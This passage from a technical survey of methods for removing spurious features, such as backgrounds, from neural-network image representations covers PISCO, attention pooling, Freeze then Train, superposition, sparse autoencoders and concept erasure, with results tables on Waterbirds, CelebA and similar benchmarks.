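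Zhou and Klindt also give conditions under which each coordinate matches a single factor. Factors and coordinates must be non-negative, there must be exactly as many coordinates as factors, and training must favour small values. ResNet-50's coordinates are non-negative because they come from a ReLU, which may help explain why Darbinyan and colleagues could partly sort them. But its 1,000 classes could constrain at most half of its coordinates, so the theorem doesn't apply to ResNet-50 directly.

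For training without labels, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved a result that explains more clearly why a nonlinear network should end up with a linear code. LeJEPA is a method that gives paired images similar representations while pushing the representations as a whole towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions. Suppose the factors are independent Gaussians and the two images of a pair have factors with correlation ρ. Each coordinate of z, viewed as a function of the factors, splits into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, … of its variance. The correlation between the coordinate's values for the two images is

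$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots$$

At ρ = 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 between paired images, while a purely quadratic one has a correlation of only 0.81. Making the representations of paired images as similar as possible therefore removes everything nonlinear, and z is again a rotation of the factors. If training only comes close to the optimum, the error is correspondingly small.

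Klindt and colleagues also proved that, when factors are independent and change by additive noise from one image to its pair, the Gaussian is the only distribution with this guarantee. An attribute with two values, such as water or land, is not Gaussian. Other results relax this restriction in particular cases. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the Gaussian is not always the only option for factors such as directions and rotations, which don't lie in a flat space. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves linear recovery, up to a constant shift, for models that predict one representation from earlier ones with Gaussian errors, whatever the overall distribution of the factors.

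These theorems make linear mixing plausible, but nobody can verify their assumptions for ordinary photographs. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking whether paired images vary equally in all directions would require access to the true factors. Researchers therefore have to test the linear model on each network.

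### Why data alone cannot fix the rotation

Even a perfect guarantee of z = Rf doesn't reveal which directions encode the bird and which the background. If the factors are independent Gaussians with variance 1, their density is

$$p(f)\propto e^{-\lVert f\rVert^2/2},$$

which depends only on the length of f. A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so the rotated factors have exactly the same distribution as the originals.

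For example, let the bird feature c and the background feature s be two such factors, and let

$$z_1=\frac{c+s}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Uncorrelated coordinates that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so z₁ and z₂ have the same joint distribution as two separate factors, even though each is an equal mixture of bird and background. Neither more data nor a better statistic would reveal the mixing. *DSReg* (2026) concludes more generally that if no function of the distribution can detect the rotation, the missing information must come from outside the distribution. Paired images don't supply it when the noise within a pair is the same in every direction, because rotating both images' factors leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged.

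Non-Gaussian factors can make it possible to recover the rotation. If c and s are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, z₁ and z₂ are still uncorrelated but not independent, because z₁ is zero exactly when z₂ is not. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. Nelson and colleagues first whiten z, which reduces any invertible linear mixing to a rotation, and then apply ICA. On a large model of cell-microscopy images, this separated biological variation from differences between experimental batches and substantially improved generalisation to new data. This is encouraging because batch differences are a natural example of a spurious feature. But ICA assumes independent factors, and in the Waterbirds training set the bird and the background are strongly correlated. ICA also doesn't label the components, so someone has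 to work out which ones are spurious.

### PISCO: learning from altered copies

Altered copies of images can supply the missing information. *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (Ngweta, Maity and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called PISCO, for "Post-processing to Isolate Style and COntent". The paper uses *style* for factors that don't cause the label, which include spurious features, and *content* for all other factors, which include the core feature.

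They write the model as u = Az, where u is the representation and z holds the factors. With z for the representation and f for the factors, this is the same as z = Mf. They cite the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues as motivation, but they let M be any left-invertible matrix because they expect the theorem's assumptions to fail in practice. The method has five steps:

1. For each of n images and each of m styles, make a copy in which that style is altered and the content is unchanged. Compute z for all the images with the frozen network.
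2. For each style, label the originals −1 and the altered copies +1. Use least squares to find the weighted sum of coordinates that best predicts this label. If several sets of weights fit equally well, take the shortest. These weights are the style direction.
3. Subtract the representation of each original from that of its altered copy. Call the difference δ.
4. Let C be the average of zzᵀ over all originals and copies, which is the covariance matrix if z has mean zero. Let D be the average of δδᵀ. The content directions are the k eigenvectors of C − λD with the largest eigenvalues.
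5. Stack the style directions and the content directions as the rows of a matrix P. To train a robust classifier, compute Pz, drop the style coordinates and use the rest.

For any direction q of length 1, step 4 uses the score

$$q^{\top}(C-\lambda D)\,q=\operatorname{mean}\,(q\cdot z)^2-\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}\,(q\cdot\delta)^2 .$$

The first term is high if the images differ a lot along q, as in PCA. The second penalises q if altering the style changes q·z. Unlike the group-aware autoencoder, PISCO doesn't need class labels to find the matrix.

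The earlier example with writing directions at 45 degrees, z = (c + s, s), shows the effect of λ. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and each image has a copy with the other background, so that δ is always 2(1, 1) or −2(1, 1). With one content direction, the method gives:

| λ | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

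When λ = 0, this is PCA, which gives a direction that mostly captures the background. As λ grows, the content direction approaches (1, −1)/√2, and the projection onto it depends only on the bird.

The copies also remove the correlation between bird and background. Even if every original waterbird were on water, each would have a copy on land, so the combined set would be balanced for every bird. In unpaired data, any correlation between background and label remains, which makes the background's direction much harder to estimate.

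#### What the theorem promises

If M is the true mixing matrix, the theorem promises that P turns the representation into

$$
Pz=PMf,\qquad PM=\begin{pmatrix}\text{diagonal}&0\\0&\text{invertible}\end{pmatrix},
$$

with the style factors listed first. Each style coordinate is then a multiple of a single style factor. The content coordinates contain no style and lose no content, although they may still mix the content factors with each other.

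The result for the style coordinates holds in the limit of infinite data. It assumes that each style label is a linear function of its style factor plus an error uncorrelated with all factors, and that no factor is an exact weighted sum of the others. Least squares then gives every other factor a weight of zero, even one correlated with the style factor, just as multiple regression separates the effects of correlated variables.

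The result for the content coordinates holds as λ goes to infinity, with more images than factors and k equal to the number of content factors. The penalty on any direction q that responds to a change of style is then infinite, so q·δ must be zero for every pair. Both images in a pair have the same content, so δ is a weighted sum of the style columns of M. If the m style changes of at least one image are linearly independent, their differences span all the style columns, and q must be perpendicular to all of them. If κ is the probability that a random image's style changes are not linearly independent, the result holds with probability at least 1 − κⁿ for n images. With κ = 0.5 and 20 images, the chance of failure is below one in a million.

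With only one style, all the differences would be parallel, so a single pair would be enough to find the direction to delete. With m styles, the differences would span at most m dimensions. This prediction can be tested on real networks.

### Tests on altered photographs

Ngweta and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images in four ways: rotating them by 15 degrees, lowering the contrast, raising the saturation and blurring them slightly. They applied PISCO to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet labels, then fitted a logistic regression to unaltered images and tested it on altered ones. In the table, leftover correlation is the root-mean-square correlation between the coordinates and the style label, measured before PISCO and then in the content part afterwards. The other columns give accuracy in per cent.

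| Alteration | Leftover before | Leftover, λ = 1 | Accuracy before | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned by 15° | 0.212 | 0.029 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 71.0 |
| Contrast | 0.243 | 0.055 | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 |
| Saturation | 0.204 | 0.048 | 69.9 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 72.1 |
| Blur | 0.090 | 0.051 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 77.5 |
| None | – | – | 87.3 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 82.6 |

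With λ = 1, accuracy rose by about six points for three of the alterations and barely fell on unaltered images. The comparison favours PISCO somewhat, because PISCO used altered images to find its matrix, while the ordinary classifier was trained without them. A classifier trained on both the original images and their altered copies would be a stricter baseline.

PISCO helped less on a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method. That network was already robust to changes in contrast, saturation and blur, and PISCO with λ = 1 slightly lowered its accuracy on all three. The network was less robust to rotation, and PISCO with λ = 10 raised its accuracy on rotated images from 62.0% to 69.7%.

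The experiment closest to Waterbirds made each alteration common in half the classes and rare in the other half during training, then reversed the pattern in the test set. PISCO improved accuracy for all four alterations on both networks. Its matrix had been computed beforehand, without using the correlation between alteration and class.

For ImageNet, Ngweta and colleagues redrew photographs in two artistic styles, those of a dog sketch and a Picasso-like dog portrait, and used the copies to fit PISCO. They tested it on those two styles and on two similar ones it had not been fitted to. The networks were a ResNet-50 and MAE, a vision transformer pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images. The table gives accuracy in per cent with λ = 1.

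| Style | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | MAE before | MAE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog sketch | 51.6 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Picasso dog | 44.5 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 51.9 |
| Woman sketch (new) | 47.8 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| Picasso self-portrait (new) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| None | 75.7 | 74.9 | 81.1 | 81.8 |

Deleting the directions helped about as much on the new styles as on the styles used for fitting, so the directions are not specific to those styles. But on ResNet-50, deleting them closed only 12% to 18% of the gap to unaltered photographs. Probably no linear map could close the whole gap, because redrawing a photograph destroys detail that helps identify the object.

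Raising λ from 1 to 50 lowered accuracy on ResNet-50 too, from 54.6% to 53.2% on dog sketches. It made almost no difference on MAE. Ngweta and colleagues recommend increasing λ only until accuracy on unaltered images starts to fall, and leaving out styles that a linear model can't easily predict from z.

### How well the linear model fits

The theorem guarantees a leftover correlation of zero, but the actual values range from 0.029 to 0.055. This gap alone doesn't refute the linear model, because the theorem requires an infinite λ and these values are for λ = 1. Even in the two-coordinate example, which is perfectly linear, λ = 1 leaves some background in the content direction.

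Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.0% to 82.6% as λ rose from 1 to 50, which is better evidence against an exactly linear model. ResNet-18 has 512 coordinates, and in the main experiments Ngweta and colleagues kept 482 content directions and dropped 30. If the four alterations changed z along only four directions, a large λ would remove those four and have nothing more to penalise. The other 26 dropped directions would have little variance, so losing them should hardly affect accuracy. The alterations must therefore affect many more than four directions, including some that help identify the object.

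The linear model is still a useful approximation. When Ngweta and colleagues dropped only four directions, with λ = 50, accuracy on unaltered images was 87.2%, almost the same as without PISCO. Accuracy rose from 67.8% to 74.7% on rotated images and from 62.5% to 72.1% on low-contrast images. Four of the 512 directions therefore account for a good deal of the harm these alterations cause. The rest probably depends on the image. Rotating a round object changes its appearance less than rotating a long one, but the linear model assumes that an alteration shifts z in the same direction for every image, and lets only the size of the shift vary.

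The style can also remain readable when the leftover correlations are small, because many weak correlations can add up. If the 482 content coordinates were uncorrelated with each other, a typical correlation of 0.029 would let a linear regression explain about 482 × 0.029² ≈ 41% of the variance in whether an image had been turned. The real coordinates may be correlated, so the true figure could be lower. A probe trained to predict the style from the whole content part would settle this, and it is the test that linear guardedness requires.

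### From artificial styles to natural backgrounds

Rotating a picture or lowering its contrast is a single, repeatable operation that affects the whole image. Backgrounds vary in many more ways. Replacing a lake with a bamboo forest changes colour, texture and brightness, and another lake and forest would differ in other ways. Even in a perfectly linear network, "water or land" might therefore involve dozens of factors instead of one. PISCO could still delete the directions for these factors, but the more it deletes, the more likely it is to lose information about the bird.

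Ngweta and colleagues tested PISCO on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their results show that it works for simple alterations and artistic styles, but not whether it works for backgrounds. Waterbirds, which they didn't use, would be a good dataset for testing this, because anyone with the bird masks can paste the same bird onto both land and water backgrounds.

Exact pairs are harder to make for most natural spurious features. Changing the apparent gender of a face in CelebA without changing the hair colour would require an image editor that reliably alters only the intended attribute. If the editor also lightened the hair a little, the pair differences would include the hair-colour direction, and PISCO would penalise the core feature along with the spurious one. Ngweta and colleagues list the need for suitable alterations as a limitation, especially for text. Removing the negative words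 from MultiNLI sentences, for instance, would sometimes change their content.

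## The view that no linear map on the final vector is enough

Every method so far has taken the final vector z as given. But pooling may merge features that were separate one step earlier, training may discard part of the core feature, and z may encode more features than it has coordinates. In each case, even the best matrix applied to z could fail.

### What average pooling does to the features

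The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-18 produces a stack of small grids, one for each channel. Each cell of a grid shows how strongly the channel responds at one place in the image. Average pooling turns every grid into a single coordinate:

$$
z_j=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W}A_j(h,w),
$$

where A_j(h, w) is the response of channel j in row h and column w. This is the step that, in Chew and Wang's account, merges features that share channels but occupy different cells.

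Their measure of mixing is the core share introduced earlier, which they call the Core Effect Percentage (CEP). With E_core(x) as the total absolute change in an output f of the network when they swap the core part of image x, and E_spu(x) as the change when they swap the spurious part, it is

$$
\mathrm{CEP}=\operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}(x)}{E_{\text{core}}(x)+E_{\text{spu}}(x)}\right]\times 100\% .
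$$

The output f depends only on the core part at 100% and only on the spurious part at 0%. It can be one cell, one coordinate or the classifier's final scores.

Their main test uses a ten-class version of Dominoes. The core part of each image is a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the handwritten digit above it matches the label in 95% of the training images. In a ResNet-18 trained on these images from random weights, whole channels typically scored around 50%, while many single cells scored close to 0% or 100%. So the digit and the photograph were still in separate places just before pooling, which then mixed them in the pooled coordinates.

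Chew and Wang's remedy, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain average with a weighted one. An attention module computes each image's weights from its grids, so cells that show the digit can get a weight near zero. Chew and Wang freeze the convolutional layers and train only this module and a new last layer, on 1,000 images in which the digit does not predict the label. DFR retrains only the last layer, on the same images. The table gives the CEP of the final scores.

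| Classifier | CEP (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9 |
| DFR | 81.6 |
| DFR with an added fully connected layer | 83.0 |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7 |
| DAR | 95.2 |
| DAR trained to predict the digit instead | 6.1 |
| Ordinary training, digit unrelated to the label | 95.6 |

DAR relies on the photograph almost as heavily as a network trained on data where the digit did not help predict the label. Retraining the last convolutional layer updates more weights than DAR does but helps less, so DAR's advantage does not come simply from having more weights to train.

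### Whether a matrix could undo the pooling

Mixed coordinates alone don't rule out a separating matrix, and pooling may even produce the kind of mixing that suits one best. Suppose that the digit affects only the top half of every grid and the photograph only the bottom half, as the scores of many single cells suggest. Let t hold each channel's average over the top half and b its average over the bottom half. Then

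$$
z=\tfrac12\,t(\text{digit})+\tfrac12\,b(\text{photograph}),
$$

which is exactly a sum of a spurious part and a core part.

Whether a matrix can split this sum depends on how many directions each part uses. If digits move z along 100 directions and photographs along 300, the 512 coordinates of a ResNet-18 are normally enough to separate them. If each part uses most of the 512 directions, the two sets must overlap, and within the overlap z contains only the total. For example, a channel that responds to curves adds its response to the digit's curves to its response to the photograph's curves. Other channels can help split that total only if they respond to the two parts in a different ratio. Chew and Wang's argument depends on the overlap, but they did not measure it.

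The scores for the final output are a closer test, since DFR can combine all the coordinates and still reaches only 81.6%. But that figure comes from one fitting procedure, and other linear classifiers might score higher. The last layer has 5,120 weights for 1,000 images, and the fit rewards accuracy rather than insensitivity to the digit. CEP is also a strict measure. In the earlier bird example, the score 2c + s classifies every image correctly, but its CEP is only 67% because flipping c changes it by 4 and flipping s changes it by 2.

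The added layer does better on a second measure of Chew and Wang's. They computed heat maps of the regions that matter to each prediction and recorded the share of the heat that falls on the photograph. This share was 70.0% for DFR, 82.5% with the added layer and 95.8% for DAR, so the added layer closes nearly half of the gap between DFR and DAR. By CEP, it closes about a tenth. Heat maps can mislead, but the disagreement between the two measures makes it hard to conclude that transforming the pooled vector is useless.

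The network in the last row of the CEP table uses ordinary average pooling and still scores 95.6%, so pooling does not force a classifier to depend on the digit. The problem arises when the channels have learned to respond to both parts.

### Accuracy with attention pooling

Chew and Wang compared accuracy on six datasets, again with ResNet-18s trained from random weights. SpuCo-Animals shows four classes of animals on misleading backgrounds. UrbanCars shows cars with two spurious cues, the background and an object beside the car. The table gives accuracy over all minority-group images combined, not worst-group accuracy.

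| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| SpuCo-Animals | 39.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

DAR beats DFR in every comparison, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On Dominoes, the two methods differ by 13.6 points in CEP but only 3.4 points in accuracy, so much of DFR's remaining sensitivity to the digit causes no errors. On Waterbirds, DAR's gain over DFR is 1.3 points, with spreads of 0.5 and 0.7 over three runs. Group DRO keeps average pooling, yet it does better than DAR on Waterbirds and equally well on Dominoes.

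On Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature is the colour of the digit itself, DAR performed about as well as DFR. The pooling account predicts this, because no choice of cells can separate a digit from its own colour. For the same reason, pooling can't explain entanglement between features that share a region, as hair colour and gender partly do in CelebA.

The experiments are weaker evidence about pretrained networks. Chew and Wang trained from random weights to exclude features learned elsewhere, and DFR reaches far higher accuracy on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50. They also repeated the comparison with pretrained weights, with a ResNet-50 and with a weaker correlation, and report that DAR kept its lead over DFR. But location may be a less reliable guide in other networks. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a ConvNeXt trained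 to recognise aircraft and found that the evidence behind a feature often extended well beyond one location. Vision transformers such as CLIP's usually take z from a special token that gathers information through attention, so uniform averaging can't explain mixing in those models.

### Core features that training leaves out

Attention pooling can't recover a core feature that the convolutional layers never learned. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) built a dataset that gives a network little reason to learn part of that feature. Each image combines a digit with a photograph of an automobile, a truck, a cat or a dog, and the photograph determines the label. In the training set, one digit appears only with automobiles and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore narrows the choice to two classes, and the network only needs to tell a vehicle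 from an animal.

The network learned this shortcut almost perfectly. When Du combined digits and photographs in any combination, the network labelled 99% of the dogs paired with the "automobile or cat" digit as cats. The table gives accuracy on all four classes and on the easier task of telling vehicles from animals.

| Classifier | Four classes | Vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits | 49.24 | 96.83 |
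| The same network after DFR | 68.12 | 97.55 |
| Trained on the photographs alone | 87.75 | 98.30 |

When DFR correctly distinguishes vehicles from animals, it picks the correct one of the two remaining classes about 70% of the time. The network trained on photographs alone does so 89% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A new last layer therefore recovers about half of that network's advantage over guessing. Du suggests that intermediate layers may have lost the information needed for the rest. The experiment doesn't rule out that z still encodes this information nonlinearly, which a nonlinear probe could test.

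Du acknowledges that perfect correlation is an extreme case. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried perfect correlation on Dominoes images, and had more success with digits and clothes than with cars and trucks. Fine distinctions that the shortcut makes unnecessary seem the most vulnerable.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, give a theory of when training neglects the core feature. They analyse a two-layer linear network that predicts a number y. The core features determine y up to noise with variance η²_core. In the training data the spurious feature equals y plus noise with variance η²_spu, while in the test data it consists of noise alone. Training error is lowest when the core feature gets the share

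$$
\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}
$$

of the weight and the spurious feature gets the rest. The less noisy feature thus gets more weight, whichever of the two defines the label.

Suppose the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, so that α is 0.2, and that the representation has only one coordinate. This coordinate is 0.2 times the core feature plus 0.8 times the spurious one, and a new last layer can only rescale it. Restoring the core feature's weight to 1 means multiplying by five, which also raises the weight on the spurious noise from 0.8 to 4.

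Real representations have many coordinates, but Ye and colleagues prove that a similar problem persists when the representation is much smaller than the input. When the core noise is lower than the spurious noise, retraining the last layer brings the error to within a factor of 1 + η²_core/η²_spu of the minimum, given enough training. When the core noise is higher, the error can remain far above the minimum.

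They tested the prediction by flipping labels, which makes the core feature less predictive of the label. On Dominoes, they compared last layers fitted to a pretrained ResNet-18 before and after training it on the spurious data. Training the network helped by 6.7 points when the core noise was lower than the spurious noise, but the benefit shrank as the core noise rose and eventually became a loss of 12 points. On Waterbirds, training the network raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with correct labels and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% of labels flipped. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

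Their method, Freeze then Train, protects features that noisy labels would push out. It applies PCA to the pretrained representation, freezes the leading components, and trains a second copy of the network to supply the remaining coordinates. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, a new last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% on this combined representation and 87.6% on an ordinarily trained one. (They define groups by background alone here, since flipped labels make the usual four groups unreliable.)

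Using only the frozen components did even slightly better, at 93.1%. The information was therefore present in linear form before the network was fine-tuned on Waterbirds, which made it harder to use. This favours linear methods on frozen pretrained networks, at least for tasks that pretraining covers as well as it covers birds.

If the final layers discard core information, a classifier with access to earlier layers should do better. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) tests this with a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The method concatenates the features from all layers and fits a linear classifier to group-balanced data, with a penalty that removes whole features. It then fits a new classifier to the highest-scoring features. The table gives worst-group accuracy with its spread over five runs. HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion images.

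| Dataset | DFR on the last layer | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 85.99 ± 0.74 | 88.59 ± 0.48 |
| HAM10000 | 67.31 ± 2.61 | 69.69 ± 1.84 |
| Waterbirds | 92.76 ± 0.37 | 90.85 ± 0.45 |

Only the gain on CelebA is clearly larger than the spread, and the result on Waterbirds is worse. Most of the selected features came from late layers. These networks seem to have discarded little that a linear classifier could have used, although early layers might hold information in a form that a linear classifier would miss.

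### More features than coordinates

Even a network that keeps all the relevant information may have too few coordinates for it. A ResNet-50 has 2,048, and photographs probably vary in many more ways than that. *Superposition* is the name for storing more features than there are coordinates. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the standard small model of it, which comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, as

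$$
z=Wf,\qquad \hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}z+b).
$$

Here the final vector is Wf, where f lists n features and W is a d × n matrix with one column per feature, and d < n. A matrix B that gave every feature its own coordinate would have to satisfy BWf = f for every f. No such B exists, because BW has rank at most d, which is less than n. An invertible d × d matrix can't do it either, because it returns only d coordinates for n features.

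One example in *Toy Models of Superposition* places five features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each feature is either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), and we read it by taking the dot product of z with its direction. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have a dot product of −0.81.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
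|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

None of the rows is clean, but subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, as the ReLU does, leaves exactly the right features in the first two. In the third row it leaves only feature 2, which is absent. A nonlinear readout can thus recover more features than there are coordinates, provided few of them occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, adds that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed together with less harm.

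A linear map can separate two chosen features despite superposition. If feature 1 is the bird and feature 2 is the background, a direction perpendicular to the background's still picks up 95% of the bird feature, but the other three features interfere. Feature 3 has a weight of −0.95, so it would cancel the bird exactly if both were equally active. With thousands of coordinates, any one feature usually interferes much less, but deleting the background can still damage features whose directions overlap with the background's.

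This is probably a minor concern for Waterbirds. Many pictures show water, so the difference between water and land is a common feature that should get a fairly clean direction. A rare feature, like a hospital's metal token on an X-ray, is more likely to share its direction with other features.

### Deleting features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition with the same kind of threshold. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form, written here for a representation z:

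$$
h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_Ez+b_E),\qquad \hat z=W_Dh+b_D,\qquad
\mathcal L=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1 .
$$

The entries of h are called *latents*, and h usually has many more entries than z. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding z, and the second pushes most latents to zero for any given image. Training needs no labels. Setting a latent to zero removes its direction from the rebuilt vector only for images where the latent was active, which no single matrix applied to z can do.

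In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used this to remove spurious features from fine-tuned networks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the representations and set to zero the 1% of latents that correlate most with the spurious attribute. They then passed the rebuilt vector to the network's unchanged last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group. ISIC is the skin-lesion data with coloured patches.

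| Network and dataset | No correction | DFR, 25 | Sparse autoencoder, 25 | DFR, 200 | Sparse autoencoder, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 58.9 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

With few labels, the sparse autoencoder method is impressive on ResNet-50, especially on ISIC, where DFR makes results worse. It also works when the labelled images all come from one class. But with 200 labels per group, DFR nearly matches it on ResNet-50 and clearly beats it on AlexNet. Each test group has only 100 images, so differences of a point or two mean little. The results suggest that sparse autoencoders reduce the number of labels needed, not that they separate features better than linear methods can.

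Ahsan and colleagues used an autoencoder because they expected that muting the network's own neurons would ruin performance. They did not test this as a control, and experiments by Darbinyan and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues suggest that deleting well-chosen ResNet-50 coordinates can help. It is unclear, then, how much the autoencoder contributed. Accuracy stayed level until they had muted over 70% of the latents. They take this as a sign of stable separation, but it may partly mean that many latents had little effect on the classifier.

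Results on CLIP are more modest. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed selected latents at different layers. On CelebA, they reversed the usual task and suppressed blondness to improve gender classification, which raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 81.11%. On Waterbirds, it rose only from 22.43% to 24.61%. Suppression worked best in the middle layers, which somewhat supports the idea that the final vector is a poor place to intervene.

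Karvonen and colleagues devised a standard test for language models. They train a probe on biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender coincide, and then delete the autoencoder latents most associated with gender. A score of 1 means the deletion recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means it recovers none (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026). In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a widely used autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B and measured a score of 0.17 after deleting ten latents and 0.35 after deleting 500.

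Neither number is very reliable. Chanin also built artificial representations whose true features he knew, and an autoencoder that recovers those features perfectly. The test ranked this perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 50 or more latents, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. The score is therefore poor evidence of whether a representation's features can be separated, or whether an autoencoder has separated them.

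Sparse autoencoders are also prone to *feature absorption*, which matters particularly for spurious features. Karvonen and colleagues describe how the sparsity penalty favours a latent for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig" over separate latents for "pig" and "mammal", because fewer latents are then active at once. Something similar could happen with ducks that nearly always appear on water. One latent might encode "duck on water" and another "water without ducks", so deleting the second would leave the water background in images of ducks, where it misleads the classifier. According to the subtitle of *Feature Hedging* (2025), correlated features also break narrow sparse autoencoders, meaning those with few latents. But Karvonen and colleagues found that adding latents often made the separation of concepts worse, except in a hierarchical design called Matryoshka.

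*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two ways of using a sparse autoencoder to remove gender information from CLIP for classifying hair colour in CelebA. Masking latents and rebuilding the vector reduced accuracy more than projecting out directions taken from the autoencoder's encoder. The projection is a linear map on the final vector, so here the nonlinear autoencoder was useful only for choosing the map.

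### A learned matrix on CLIP vectors

The most direct evidence against this whole view comes from UrbanCars. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, learned a single square matrix for frozen CLIP vectors and then fitted a linear classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 81.18%, compared with 38.71% for a linear classifier on the original vectors. (The latter's overall accuracy is also 81.18%, presumably by coincidence.)

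Their method uses class labels but no labels for the background or the added object. It selects pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have unusually similar representations, and trains the matrix to push them apart. It also pulls together images of the same class that lie far from each other. Of the 986 different-class pairs it selected, 94.8% share the background, the object or both, compared with 18.1% of all 16 million such pairs. Pushing the selected pairs apart therefore forces the matrix to rely on what distinguishes the cars.

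Other linear methods failed badly on the same vectors. PRISM uses a language model to identify attributes that might be spurious, then learns a projection that removes them. Its worst-group accuracy was 3.23%, and 17.74% when Mertia and colleagues supplied the true attributes. They attribute the failure partly to overlap between the text-derived directions for the background and the object, which have a cosine of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other. Overlap alone shouldn't make the method fail, since a projection can remove the entire plane that contains both directions. The text prompts probably gave directions that differ from those along which the images vary, or that also carry information about the car.

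## Whether the spurious part can be found when label and attribute are correlated

Deleting the background from z requires knowing where z encodes it. PISCO learns this from pairs of images with the same content, but such pairs are often hard to make. The usual alternative is to take ordinary images labelled "water" or "land" and delete whatever helps a linear probe predict those labels. In data like the Waterbirds training set, where bird type and background are correlated, the bird also helps predict the label, so this can delete part of the core feature.

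### Erasing an attribute with linear maps

The standard methods come from research on *concept erasure*, which tries to remove attributes such as gender from representations, often of text. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced one called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). Applied to backgrounds, it has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the background from z, and call its weights w₀.
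2. Subtract from every z the part that lies along w₀. This classifier now gives every image the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, delete its weights w₁ in the same way, and continue until no classifier beats a constant guess.

The final map is the product of all these projections:

$$
P=P_m\cdots P_1P_0,\qquad P_i=I-\frac{w_iw_i^{\top}}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}.
$$

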